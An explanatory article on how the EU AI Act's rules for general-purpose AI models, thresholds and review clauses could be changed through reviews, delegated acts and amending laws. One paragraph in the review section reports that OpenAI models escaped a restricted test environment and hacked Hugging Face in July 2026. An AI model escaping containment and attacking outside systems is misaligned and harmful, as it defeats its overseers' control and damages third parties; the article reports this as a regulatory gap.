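# How the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models could be reopened at later reviews

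## What do the EU's rules on AI models require, and who can change them?

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the European Commission calls it the first comprehensive legal framework on AI worldwide in its overview *AI Act*. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished products, and sorts them by use. It bans a few uses and sets strict requirements for others, such as scoring exams or sifting job applications. Chapter V regulates the general-purpose models that many such products are built on, and it puts extra duties on the companies that provide the most capable models.

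Those extra duties can change. The Commission must review the Act at set dates and keep certain thresholds in line with the technology, and the EU's legislators can amend any part of the Act by passing another law. They have done so once, with the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026. (An omnibus is one proposal that amends several EU laws.) The Digital Omnibus hardly changed the model rules. The copy of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, keeps online lists no amendments to Articles 51 to 55, so the classification rules and providers' duties remain as legislators wrote them in 2024.

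### Two levels of duty

The legal definition of a general-purpose AI model, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces with *Annex XIII*, covers a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into a variety of other products. The obvious example is the large language model inside a chatbot. The chatbot is a system, and the model is the trained component that generates its replies. The same model may also run inside a coding tool or a bank's help desk.

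Generality is hard to measure, so the Commission uses a rule of thumb. According to its overview *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one elementary calculation, so the total measures the amount of computing used in training.

The European Commission's text of *Article 53* sets out four basic duties for every provider of a general-purpose AI model. The provider must keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect rights holders' reservations of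 rights. It must also publish a summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. Providers of free and open-source models who publish the weights are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

Companies that offer a model in the EU have the same duties wherever they are based. A company outside the EU, for example in California or Hangzhou, normally also has to appoint a representative in the EU before offering its model there.

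Article 55 adds a second level for providers of systemic-risk models. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the whole Act, has the current wording:

- Evaluation: providers must test the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
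- Risk mitigation: they must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether the risks come from developing the model, releasing it or using it.
- Incident reporting: they must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
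- Cybersecurity: they must adequately protect both the model and its physical infrastructure.

These requirements take up less than a page of law, and Article 55 does not specify how many tests a provider must run, what level of risk is too high or how much security is adequate. Much of that detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025 whose safety and security chapter concerns only systemic-risk models. Providers may use the code to demonstrate compliance until European standards bodies publish a harmonised standard. A provider that follows neither must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Most of the relevant providers have signed the code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026). The Commission and the industry could therefore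 loosen or tighten much of what these companies do in practice without amending Article 55.

The Omnibus's only edit to Chapter V was to Article 56(6), where it removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code of practice and give it general validity across the EU. The Commission must still assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board, which represents the member states. If the AI Office finds a code inadequate, the Commission can replace it with common rules through an implementing act. Such an act sets out how to apply a law, and a committee of member-state representatives votes on it.

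### How a model comes to carry systemic risk

The AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale along the value chain. That impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole (definition included in the Future of Life Institute's copy of *Article 55*). The European Commission's examples include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

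The definition contains no figure for compute. The figure comes in at the next stage, as evidence.

Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Benchmarks and other technical tools are supposed to establish whether a model has high-impact capabilities, but this takes work and people can dispute the results. The Act therefore also presumes that a model has them when the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the Commission's rule-of-thumb threshold for counting a model as general-purpose.

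Suppose a company plans a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of it becoming known that the model will. For a planned run of this size, the two weeks can start well before training ends. The company may submit arguments with its notification that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. The company must prove this. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, it must reject them, and the model stays in the systemic-risk class. If the company never notifies the Commission, the Commission may designate the model once it finds out.

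The Commission may designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as one with systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the criteria for this decision in *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*. The first three are the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the quality or size of the data set, and training compute, so compute is one of several criteria. In the recital that explains the system, also reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the legislators present individual designation as a complement to the threshold, for models that fall below it but have capabilities or impact just as great as those above it.

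A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation under these criteria once six months have passed, giving objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 contains no matching right for a model classified through the compute presumption. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

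The threshold creates a presumption of systemic risk but does not define it. The provider of a model above the threshold can in principle rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below it. Raising the threshold would change which companies have to notify the Commission and which side has to make the case. That matters a lot in practice, because a regulator with limited staff will not examine every model below the threshold. It would not change the definition of systemic risk or the Commission's power to designate models.

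### Dates, enforcement and fines

The model rules in Chapter V of the Act have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers for breaking them until 2 August 2026. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives that later start date for Article 101, which covers the fines. Under the Future of Life Institute's text of *Article 111*, providers that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make it comply.

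Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to demand information, request access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to mitigate risks. It can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Office calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases that dialogue does not resolve.

The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure when turnover exceeds EUR 500 million, as it does for all the large developers. A company with a turnover of EUR 20 billion could be fined up to EUR 600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must hear the provider and find that it acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission must also take into account any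 commitments the provider made under a code of practice, which gives providers another reason to sign one. The Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Anyone reviewing these rules in the coming year will have little enforcement to judge them by. As of early October 2026, the power to fine has been in force for two months, and some models do not yet have to comply.

### Who decides

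The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws and enforces the model rules itself. Its AI Office carries out the supervision but has no separate legal standing, because the Act treats every reference to the office as a reference to the Commission. The 60-member scientific panel advises the AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks. EU citizens directly elect the 720 members of the European Parliament. The Council of the EU brings together ministers from the 27 national governments.

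The EU normally passes a new law through the ordinary legislative procedure, in which the Commission proposes the law and Parliament and the Council must both agree on its text. The two institutions adopted the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) on a Commission proposal, under the treaty article on the single market. Parliament usually decides by a majority of the votes cast.

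The Council needs a qualified majority, which is at least 55% of member states (15 of the 27) representing at least 65% of the EU population. A blocking minority must include at least four member states representing more than 35% of the population, which prevents three large countries from blocking a law by themselves. An abstention doesn't count towards the 55% or the 65%, so it has the same effect as a vote against.

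A delegated act is a measure by which the Commission amends or supplements non-essential parts of a law. It takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects in time. Under the EU treaties, Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object (361 if every seat is filled), and the Council needs a qualified majority. A group of governments big enough to block a new law may therefore be far too small to stop the Commission from changing the compute threshold by delegated act.

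Six routes could lead to a change in the model rules or in how providers have to apply them:

| Route | What it can alter | Who starts it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review under the Act's own clauses | Nothing directly; it can lead to a proposal for a new law | The Commission, by dates in the Act | Nobody can veto the review; any proposal needs Parliament and Council |
| Delegated act | The compute threshold, benchmarks and indicators, designation criteria and documentation annexes, but not the Article 55 duties | The Commission | Parliament, by a majority of all members, or the Council, by a qualified majority |
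| Guidelines | How the Commission reads the Act, for example the 10^23 FLOP rule of thumb | The Commission | Neither Parliament nor Council has a vote; the Court of Justice can reject the reading |
| Code of practice | The detailed measures that signatories use to show compliance | The AI Office, with providers and outside experts | Neither Parliament nor Council has a vote; the Commission can find the code inadequate, and providers can refuse to sign |
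| Implementing act with common rules | How providers carry out Articles 53 and 55, if the AI Office finds the code inadequate | The Commission | A committee of member-state representatives |
| Amending law, including an omnibus | Any part of the Act, including the Article 55 duties, the definitions and the fines | The Commission, with a proposal | A majority in Parliament or a blocking minority in the Council |

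## What do the Act's own review clauses require, and by when?

Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to check at fixed intervals whether the law needs changing. Only one of its thirteen paragraphs, on energy efficiency, mentions general-purpose AI models, and none mentions the compute threshold or the duties in Article 55. Other reviews can still cover the rules on these models, because they apply to the whole Act or to the office that enforces it.

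The Digital Omnibus on AI did not change Article 112, so the review dates are still the ones legislators chose in 2024. In the final text on the Council of the EU's website, the amendments go straight from Article 111 to Article 113. The wording in Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of July 2026 also matches the European Commission's *Article 112*, a copy from before the omnibus.

### Which reviews reach the model rules

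Under paragraph 1, the Commission must assess once a year, until its delegated powers under the Act expire, whether to amend the list of prohibited practices in Article 5 and the list of high-risk uses in Annex III. Both lists concern AI systems, so the yearly review does not cover Chapter V.

Four more reviews are due on 2 August 2028. Paragraph 2 requires a report on the areas covered by the high-risk list, the systems that carry transparency duties, and amendments that would make supervision and governance more effective. The governance part covers the AI Office and the scientific panel, so it could change how the Commission supervises model providers, but not what the providers have to do.

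Paragraph 4 lists what that report must cover, and the list mostly concerns national authorities. It includes their money and staff, the fines that member states impose under Article 99, and the number of companies entering the market. It omits Article 101, which covers fines on model providers. The list also includes harmonised standards, and a standard covering Articles 53 and 55 would matter a good deal to model providers, who for now rely mostly on the code of practice.

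Paragraph 5 requires the Commission to evaluate whether the AI Office has enough powers, whether to upgrade it and whether to give it more resources. Unlike the other 2028 reviews, this one happens only once. It is also a self-assessment, since the AI Office is legally part of the Commission.

Critics already say the office has too few resources. Its AI safety unit has only about 40 people, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Axel Voss, a German centre-right member of the European Parliament, has complained that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like. In a recital to the omnibus, legislators told the Commission to give the office adequate staff and money, including enough permanent technical experts. But recitals are not binding, and this one defers to the EU budget. The EU's next seven-year budget is due to start in January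 2028, so if a report that August found the office short of staff, the largest decision about its funding would already have been made. The smaller yearly budgets would have to make up the difference.

The evaluation will be able to draw on about two years of enforcement. The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety and security, including independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. By November the Commission was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent safety incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter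 #115*). How the office uses the answers will be better evidence of its powers than the requests themselves.

Paragraph 6, the one that names general-purpose models, requires the Commission to report on progress towards technical standards for developing them energy-efficiently and to assess whether further measures are needed, "including binding measures". Providers already have to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption, but a binding efficiency rule would be a new duty. It could apply to every general-purpose model, with or without systemic risk. No other part of Article 112 explicitly raises the possibility of tightening the model rules.

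The fourth 2028 review, in paragraph 7, covers voluntary codes of conduct for AI systems that are not high-risk. Article 112 sets no date for reviewing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is separate from these codes.

The broadest review is due a year later, by 2 August 2029, and every four years after that. Paragraph 3 requires a public report on the evaluation and review of the whole Regulation. This is the only report that must cover Articles 51 to 55, but the Act specifies just two topics for it: the structure of enforcement and the possible need for a separate EU agency. The Commission may decide how closely to examine the compute threshold or the systemic-risk duties.

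That report could cover how the Act treats models before release. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the account that Uuk summarises, enforcement in this case was unclear because the Act generally exempts testing done before a model reaches the market. Closing that gap would require amending Article 2, which sets the Act's scope, and perhaps Chapter V.

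A last report, due by 2 August 2031 under paragraph 13, must assess enforcement after the first years of application and address the question of an agency again. The remaining paragraphs are mostly procedural. They require national authorities to supply information on request, and the Commission to take account of the positions of Parliament, the Council, the Board and "other relevant bodies or sources". A scientific panel opinion or a parliamentary resolution could therefore inform a review without anyone having to reopen the law.

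The omnibus left less evidence for the 2028 reports, because it postponed the main high-risk duties without moving the reviews. Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission's report on supervision is due on the day the second group starts to apply. By then, the rules on general-purpose models in Chapter V will have applied for three years, and older models will have had to comply for one. Chapter V will therefore be one of the few parts of the Act with much evidence of how it works in practice.

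### What a report can set in motion

A report does not itself change the law. Under paragraph 10 the Commission must propose amendments "if necessary", and the 2029 and 2031 reports must come with a proposal "where appropriate". The Commission decides whether either condition is met, so it can publish a critical report and propose nothing. It can also propose an amendment in a year when no report is due.

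Parliament and the Council can ask the Commission for a proposal but cannot introduce one themselves. Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) lets Parliament make the request by a majority of all its members. Article 241 gives the Council a similar right by simple majority (14 of the 27 governments). The Commission must give reasons if it refuses.

Parliament used this right in October 2020, when it asked for laws on the ethics of AI and on liability for the damage AI causes. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and a liability directive in September 2022, then withdrew the directive in 2025 before Parliament and the Council had agreed on it. Parliament can therefore put a subject on the agenda, but the Commission keeps much of the control over what happens next.

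The Commission's reporting deadlines are easier to enforce than its duty to propose amendments. If it misses a deadline fixed in law, another EU institution or a member state can in principle sue it for failure to act. Sweden won such a case in 2015, over criteria for hormone-disrupting chemicals that the Commission should have adopted two years earlier. A similar ruling on Article 112 would require the Commission to deliver the overdue report, but could hardly require it to propose amendments, because the words "if necessary" give it wide discretion.

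Once the Commission makes a proposal, though, members of Parliament and national governments can also change its content. Even if the bill were only meant to strengthen the AI Office, they could use it to reopen the threshold or the Article 55 duties. Companies and campaigners who want those rules changed might therefore gain more from a modest proposal in 2028 than from a long report.

### The first yearly review

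The Commission has so far completed one review under Article 112. It missed the August 2025 deadline (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI Act’s bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*) and sent the report to Parliament and the Council on 20 May 2026. The Council circulated the report as document 9543/26.

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) drew on consultations with member states through subgroups of the AI Board, a public consultation and searches of AI incident databases. The Commission would recommend a new ban only if a practice undermined EU values or fundamental rights and neither the existing bans nor other EU laws covered it. It would recommend adding a high-risk use only if the risk was at least equal to that of the uses already on the list.

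Most member states in the relevant subgroup saw no need to change the bans, and nine confirmed this in writing. They argued that the bans had applied only since February 2025 and that nobody was enforcing them yet. One government suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware that could harm critical infrastructure. This suggestion came closest to the concerns behind the systemic-risk rules. The Commission thought other EU laws seemed to cover the danger well enough, but marked it for further monitoring.

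The consultation drew 547 responses. Slightly more than 10% proposed extra bans, and around 20% wanted changes to the high-risk list. The Commission treated everyone who left these questions blank as satisfied with the current lists, so the responses are weak evidence that most respondents were content.

The incident search started with 3,791 reports from January 2024 to May 2025 in an OECD database. Almost half fell outside the AI Act or under other EU laws. The Commission looked more closely at about 30% and set aside incidents that were still hypothetical. It acknowledged that the database relied mostly on media coverage and that many entries were too short to classify properly.

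From all this it identified one potential gap in the law: the bans did not cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It chose to monitor several other subjects, including therapy chatbots, emotion recognition in migration, financial scams and political disinformation. It declined to consider adding new areas to the high-risk list because that review is not due until 2028. The exercise also excluded general-purpose models and AI inside regulated products.

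Legislators were already closing the gap when the report appeared. Bertuzzi wrote in March 2026 that the Commission had told Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of Parliament, that the existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes, and that lawmakers and governments were pushing for an explicit ban in the omnibus talks. Parliament adopted its position on the omnibus on 16 June, less than four weeks after the report, and the new bans apply from 2 December 2026. The recital explaining them cites the yearly review, but the review seems to have supported a decision already under way rather than prompted it.

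The method would need changes before anyone used it on systemic-risk models. The incident data stopped a year before publication, which is a long time for this technology. The method also sets aside hypothetical incidents, which makes some sense for deciding whether to ban a particular product but not for assessing systemic risk, because the legal definition of systemic risk includes reasonably foreseeable harm. Waiting until a model had helped cause a biological attack would defeat the purpose of the rules. Article 112(11) requires the AI Office to develop a common method only for the lists of AI systems, so the office can design a different one for models.

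The next yearly assessment is due in 2026. The Commission has said that it can evaluate the bans more substantively only once they have applied for at least a year and common problems begin to emerge. It could reasonably say the same about the rules on general-purpose models, which would make an ambitious report before 2028 unlikely.

### The reports and the 2029 elections

The general evaluation of the AI Act is due about eight weeks after the next European Parliament election, which is scheduled for June 2029.

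| Date | Event | Relevance to the model rules |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | Review of prohibited practices and high-risk uses | None directly |
| 2 August 2028 | Reports on governance, the AI Office, energy-efficiency standards and codes of conduct | Supervision, powers and energy use |
| April 2029 (expected) | Parliament's last session before the elections | Practical deadline for finishing an amending law |
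| June 2029 | European elections | New majorities in Parliament |
| Mid-July 2029 (expected) | The new Parliament first meets | Committees form and choose their chairs |
| 2 August 2029 | General evaluation of the Act | All of Chapter V |
| 31 October 2029 | The current Commission's term ends | A new Commission decides what to propose |
| 2 August 2031 | Assessment of enforcement | Enforcement structure and a possible agency |

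If the Commission publishes its 2028 reports on time and attaches a proposal, Parliament and the Council would have between eight and nine months to pass it before the election break. The Digital Omnibus on AI took less than eight months from proposal to signature, from 19 November 2025 to 8 July 2026. At that speed, a bill proposed on 2 August 2028 would be ready in late March 2029. The original AI Act took more than three years, and a bill that took as long would be ready in autumn 2031. A small amendment could just pass before the elections, but one that led to a dispute over who counts as a systemic-risk provider probably could not. If the 2028 reports were delayed as long as the first yearly review was, they would not arrive until May 2029.

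A bill that isn't finished before the election can still pass. Under Parliament's rules unfinished business lapses, but the new Parliament can decide to resume it, and positions already adopted in plenary normally stand. However, some of the negotiators who know the bill will have lost their seats or moved to other committees, and their successors may want different things.

A general evaluation published on 2 August 2029 would come about two weeks after the new Parliament first sat, during its summer break. The Commission that wrote it would have three months left in office. It could legally attach a proposal, but it would have little reason to propose major, contested legislation that its successor would have to finish or withdraw. It would more likely describe the options and leave the choice to the next Commission.

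Members of Parliament could still use the report in the autumn, when they hold hearings with the proposed commissioners before voting on the new Commission. They could ask the candidate responsible for technology what he or she intends to do about the findings, and a promise made there would carry some political weight.

A new Commission can take about a year or longer to propose legislation, even when it is keen to act. When Ursula von der Leyen sought the presidency in 2019, she promised AI legislation within her first 100 days. Her Commission took office that December and proposed the AI Act almost seventeen months later. Her second Commission took office in December 2024 and proposed the omnibus after almost twelve months. Two cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but if the next Commission took as long, it would propose changes based on the 2029 report between late 2030 and spring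 2031. Legislators would then begin negotiating over the official evaluation of the systemic-risk rules more than five years after those rules began to apply.

Later evaluations fit the electoral calendar only slightly better. The second general evaluation is due in August 2033, about ten months before the 2034 elections.

### Two reviews of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has a very similar review clause. Its Article 97 required a report by 25 May 2020 and every four years after that. It also requires the Commission to propose amendments "if necessary", in view of developments in information technology. The GDPR has applied since May 2018, long enough to show what such a clause does in practice.

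The Commission published its first evaluation of the GDPR in June 2020, a month late. It concluded that the regulation had largely met its objectives and did not recommend reopening it, but said it would explore targeted amendments later, such as to the records small companies must keep and the age at which children can consent to the use of their data. The second report was due in May 2024 and appeared on 25 July, nine days after a newly elected Parliament first met. The Commission again did not recommend reopening the GDPR. It called for stronger enforcement, more help for small companies and more consistent interpretation by national regulators.

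Sixteen months later the Commission proposed substantial amendments to the GDPR anyway, although the next GDPR report was not due until 2028. Its digital omnibus of 19 November 2025, published alongside a separate omnibus on AI, would among other things narrow the definition of personal data and make it easier to train AI on such data. The proposal was part of a wider campaign to cut the cost of regulation, which grew after Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, published his report on European competitiveness in September 2024.

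The GDPR reviews were of some use. In May 2025 the Commission proposed to relax record-keeping for smaller companies, one of the two ideas it had listed in its 2020 report. It acted only after five years and a change in political mood.

The Commission proposed the first amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, six months before it delivered any report under Article 112. It could also use its digital fitness check, an evaluation of how EU digital laws work together, to justify changes before the 2028 reports. Companies that want the systemic-risk duties loosened and groups that want them tightened therefore have little reason to wait until August 2029.

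## What can the Commission change without a new law?

The Commission can change which models carry the systemic-risk duties and how companies show that they comply, but it cannot delete or rewrite the duties. The Commission explains in its FAQ that amending the AI Act generally takes legislation, but that the compute threshold is one of the exceptions. It can change the threshold with a delegated act, which is binding law. It can also use non-binding instruments, such as guidelines, which are faster and give Parliament and the Council no vote.

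### What delegated acts can alter

Four provisions of Chapter V let the Commission adopt delegated acts:

| Provision | What the Commission may do | What could change for providers |
|---|---|---|
| Article 51(3) | Amend the thresholds in Article 51(1) and (2), and supplement benchmarks and indicators | Which models the law presumes to have high-impact capabilities |
| Article 52(4) | Specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII | Which models the Commission can designate individually |
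| Article 53(5) | Set out methods for measuring and calculating items in the technical documentation | How providers count compute and energy use |
| Article 53(6) | Amend Annexes XI and XII | What providers must document for the authorities and for companies that build on their models |

Article 51(3) matters most because it covers the compute threshold, which the Commission may raise or lower. The article ties any change to the state of the art, and gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capabilities with less compute, which is an argument for lowering the threshold. More efficient hardware makes big training runs affordable for more companies, so a fixed threshold starts to cover models well behind the frontier, which is an argument for raising it.

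Article 51 also mentions benchmarks without naming any. A delegated act could specify for the first time which tests count and what score is high enough.

Annex XIII sets the criteria for designating individual models. Besides model size, data and compute, they include the types of input and output a model handles, its benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission could change that number too. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), an external study published by the Commission's research service, examines reach as a reason to classify a model.

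The powers in Article 53 are more technical, but they come closest to changing what the duties require. Part of Annex XI applies only to systemic-risk models and requires details of evaluations, adversarial testing and system architecture. The Commission can lengthen or shorten that list to keep up with the technology. A longer list would push companies to test more, or at least to document more of their testing. Common methods for measuring compute would also matter to companies close to the threshold, because the counting method can decide whether a model is over it.

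The Commission does not seem in a hurry to use all four powers. In February 2026 it listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for the year, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). It "de-prioritised" the systemic-risk criteria and energy reporting, which appear to correspond to Articles 52(4) and 53(5). It is unclear from the note whether these could still be adopted in 2026.

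### From draft to binding law

To raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, for example, the Commission would have to follow the procedure in *Article 97*, which is the same for all delegated acts under the AI Act.

The Commission must first consult experts from every member state. They give advice but do not vote, unlike the committee for implementing acts. Under a 2016 agreement between the EU institutions, which Article 97 cites, Parliament and the Council receive the drafts at the same time as the national experts and can send their own experts to the meetings. The Commission also normally publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment. Governments would therefore know about a proposed change to the threshold in advance and have plenty of time to object.

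The Commission then adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time. They have three months to object, and either of them can extend this by another three. The act can enter into force before the deadline if both tell the Commission that they will not object. The objection period for an act notified on 1 March 2027 would normally end on 1 June, or on 1 September if extended. Even a contested delegated act would therefore take less time than the Digital Omnibus on AI did, not counting the Commission's preparatory work.

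Parliament and the Council cannot amend a delegated act, but either can stop the whole act by objecting. A member of Parliament who thinks that 3 × 10^25 FLOP would be a sensible threshold has to choose between the 10^26 in the Commission's act and the 10^25 already in the law. This gives the Commission a lot of control over the outcome, but also a reason to find out beforehand what the other two institutions will tolerate. If either objects, the Commission can adopt a revised act, propose a law instead or give up.

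### When the power expires

The Commission's delegated powers over models run for five years from 1 August 2024 and renew automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects in time. The Digital Omnibus on AI did not change these dates. It added two delegated powers, under Articles 2(13) and 30(2), but these do not concern general-purpose models and have their own five-year term from 27 July 2026.

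| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 November 2028 | Deadline for the Commission's report on how it has used the powers |
| 1 May 2029 | Last day for Parliament or the Council to oppose renewal |
| 1 August 2029 | End of the first five-year term |
| 2 August 2029 | General evaluation of the AI Act due |

The May deadline falls shortly after Parliament's last expected session before the elections, so the outgoing members would have to decide on renewal. They would have the Commission's report on the delegation, and perhaps the 2028 reports on governance and the AI Office, but not the general evaluation.

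Parliament or the Council can revoke the delegation at any time, so the next Parliament could still do so after the May deadline. Either can revoke a single power, such as the one over the threshold, and leave the rest in place. A revocation takes effect the day after it is published in the EU's Official Journal, or on a later date set in the decision.

Revocation does not undo delegated acts already in force. If the Commission had raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and Parliament then revoked the power, the threshold would stay at 10^26 and only a new law could lower it. Members who want a lower figure need to object within the three- or six-month objection period. If the power instead lapsed while the threshold was still 10^25, the threshold would stay there and cover more and more models, because developers tend to use more compute for each generation.

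Opposing renewal altogether could also end the yearly reviews of prohibited practices and high-risk uses, which last only as long as the delegation.

### Why the Article 55 duties are out of reach

Article 97 lists every provision under which the Commission can adopt delegated acts. The list does not include Article 55, the definition of systemic risk, the fines or the Commission's enforcement powers. The Commission therefore cannot use a delegated act to remove, say, the duty in Article 55 to report serious incidents.

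Legislators could not simply add such a power in a later law. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), they can let the Commission supplement or amend only "non-essential elements" of a law, and they must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegation.

In *Parliament v Council* (C-355/10), decided in September 2012, the Court of Justice explained what counts as essential. The Council had adopted rules for patrols at the EU's sea borders as a supplement to the Schengen Borders Code. They let border guards stop, board and search ships, detain people on board and take them to a country outside the EU. Parliament argued that this went far beyond a technical supplement, and the Court annulled the rules. It held that a provision is essential if adopting it requires political choices in which legislators must weigh conflicting interests.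 It also pointed to the rules' effect on fundamental rights. The Court added that legislators cannot make a provision non-essential just by labelling it so, because the classification must rest on objective factors that judges can review.

The Council had used a procedure that predated Article 290, but the distinction between essential and non-essential elements is the same. The Article 55 duties fit the Court's description of essential elements well, because legislators had to weigh public safety against the cost to developers and decide which companies should bear it. A delegated act that removed the duty to evaluate models would reopen that choice.

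Changing the threshold is easier to defend. The threshold only creates a presumption, so moving it leaves intact the basic political decision that the most capable models carry extra duties. An extreme change would be harder to defend. If the Commission set the threshold at 10^30 FLOP, for example, far above any known training run, the presumption would apply to no known model, and a court could reasonably see that as repealing part of the law.

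A second ruling limits the form that a delegated act can take. *Parliament v Commission* (C-286/14), decided in March 2016, concerned the Connecting Europe Facility, an infrastructure programme. Legislators had allowed the Commission to add detail to the programme's funding priorities, and the Commission did this by inserting a new part into an annex of the regulation. The Court annulled the act because the Commission had the power to supplement the regulation but had amended it instead. Supplementing a law means fleshing it out in a separate act, within the framework that legislators have set, whereas amending it means changing or repealing parts of the text itself.

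Article 51(3) lets the Commission "amend" the thresholds, so it can replace the number in Article 51(2) directly. The Commission may only "supplement" benchmarks and indicators, so it would be safer to put those in a separate act. Using the wrong power could give a company grounds to challenge its classification.

The Digital Omnibus on AI gives some idea of how much legislators are willing to delegate. The new Article 2(13), which Osborne Clarke reproduces, lets the Commission limit certain requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products where other EU product law gives equivalent or better protection. According to Recital 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the overall level of protection must not fall. A future law could create a similar power for Article 55, for example to switch off part of the cybersecurity duty where another EU law already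 covers it, but the conditions would need to be at least as tight. A general permission to lighten the duties would probably not survive a challenge under Article 290.

### Could the Commission replace FLOP with another measure?

Many critics of the threshold want the Commission to judge models by what they can do rather than by how much computing power was used to train them. Whether a delegated act could make that change depends on what "amend the thresholds" means, which no court has decided.

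There is a decent case for a broad reading. Article 51(3) refers to the "thresholds" listed in paragraphs 1 and 2, but only paragraph 2 contains a number, while paragraph 1 contains the underlying test of high-impact capabilities. Arguably, then, legislators meant "thresholds" to cover more than a quantity of FLOP. Recital 111 also calls the figure an "initial threshold" and describes compute as one of the relevant approximations for capability when the Act entered into force. If compute stops being a good approximation, keeping it as the only measure would defeat the purpose of updating the law.

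But under the same recital, the Commission should adjust the FLOP threshold over time and supplement it with benchmarks and indicators. Nothing in it suggests that benchmarks should replace the threshold. Article 51(2) measures training in FLOP, and a power to change a threshold does not obviously include a power to change what it measures. The ruling on the Connecting Europe Facility also makes it risky for the Commission to stretch the wording of a delegation. Recitals do not help much against clear wording in an article. As *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains, courts use them to interpret the law, but they don't bind on their own.

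The Commission took a middle position in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers it wrote while the code of practice was still a draft. It said it could adjust the value of the threshold "and/or" introduce additional thresholds. This seems about right, because replacing FLOP altogether would carry a real risk of annulment, while adding a capability measure alongside it looks fairly safe.

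The Commission could publish a list of benchmarks with scores that indicate high-impact capabilities. This would achieve much of what the critics want, at least for models that the compute threshold misses. Article 52 requires a provider to notify any model that meets the capability test in Article 51(1)(a), whether or not it is above the compute threshold. A company whose model reached the listed scores with only 5 × 10^24 FLOP would find it hard to claim that it had no duty to notify.

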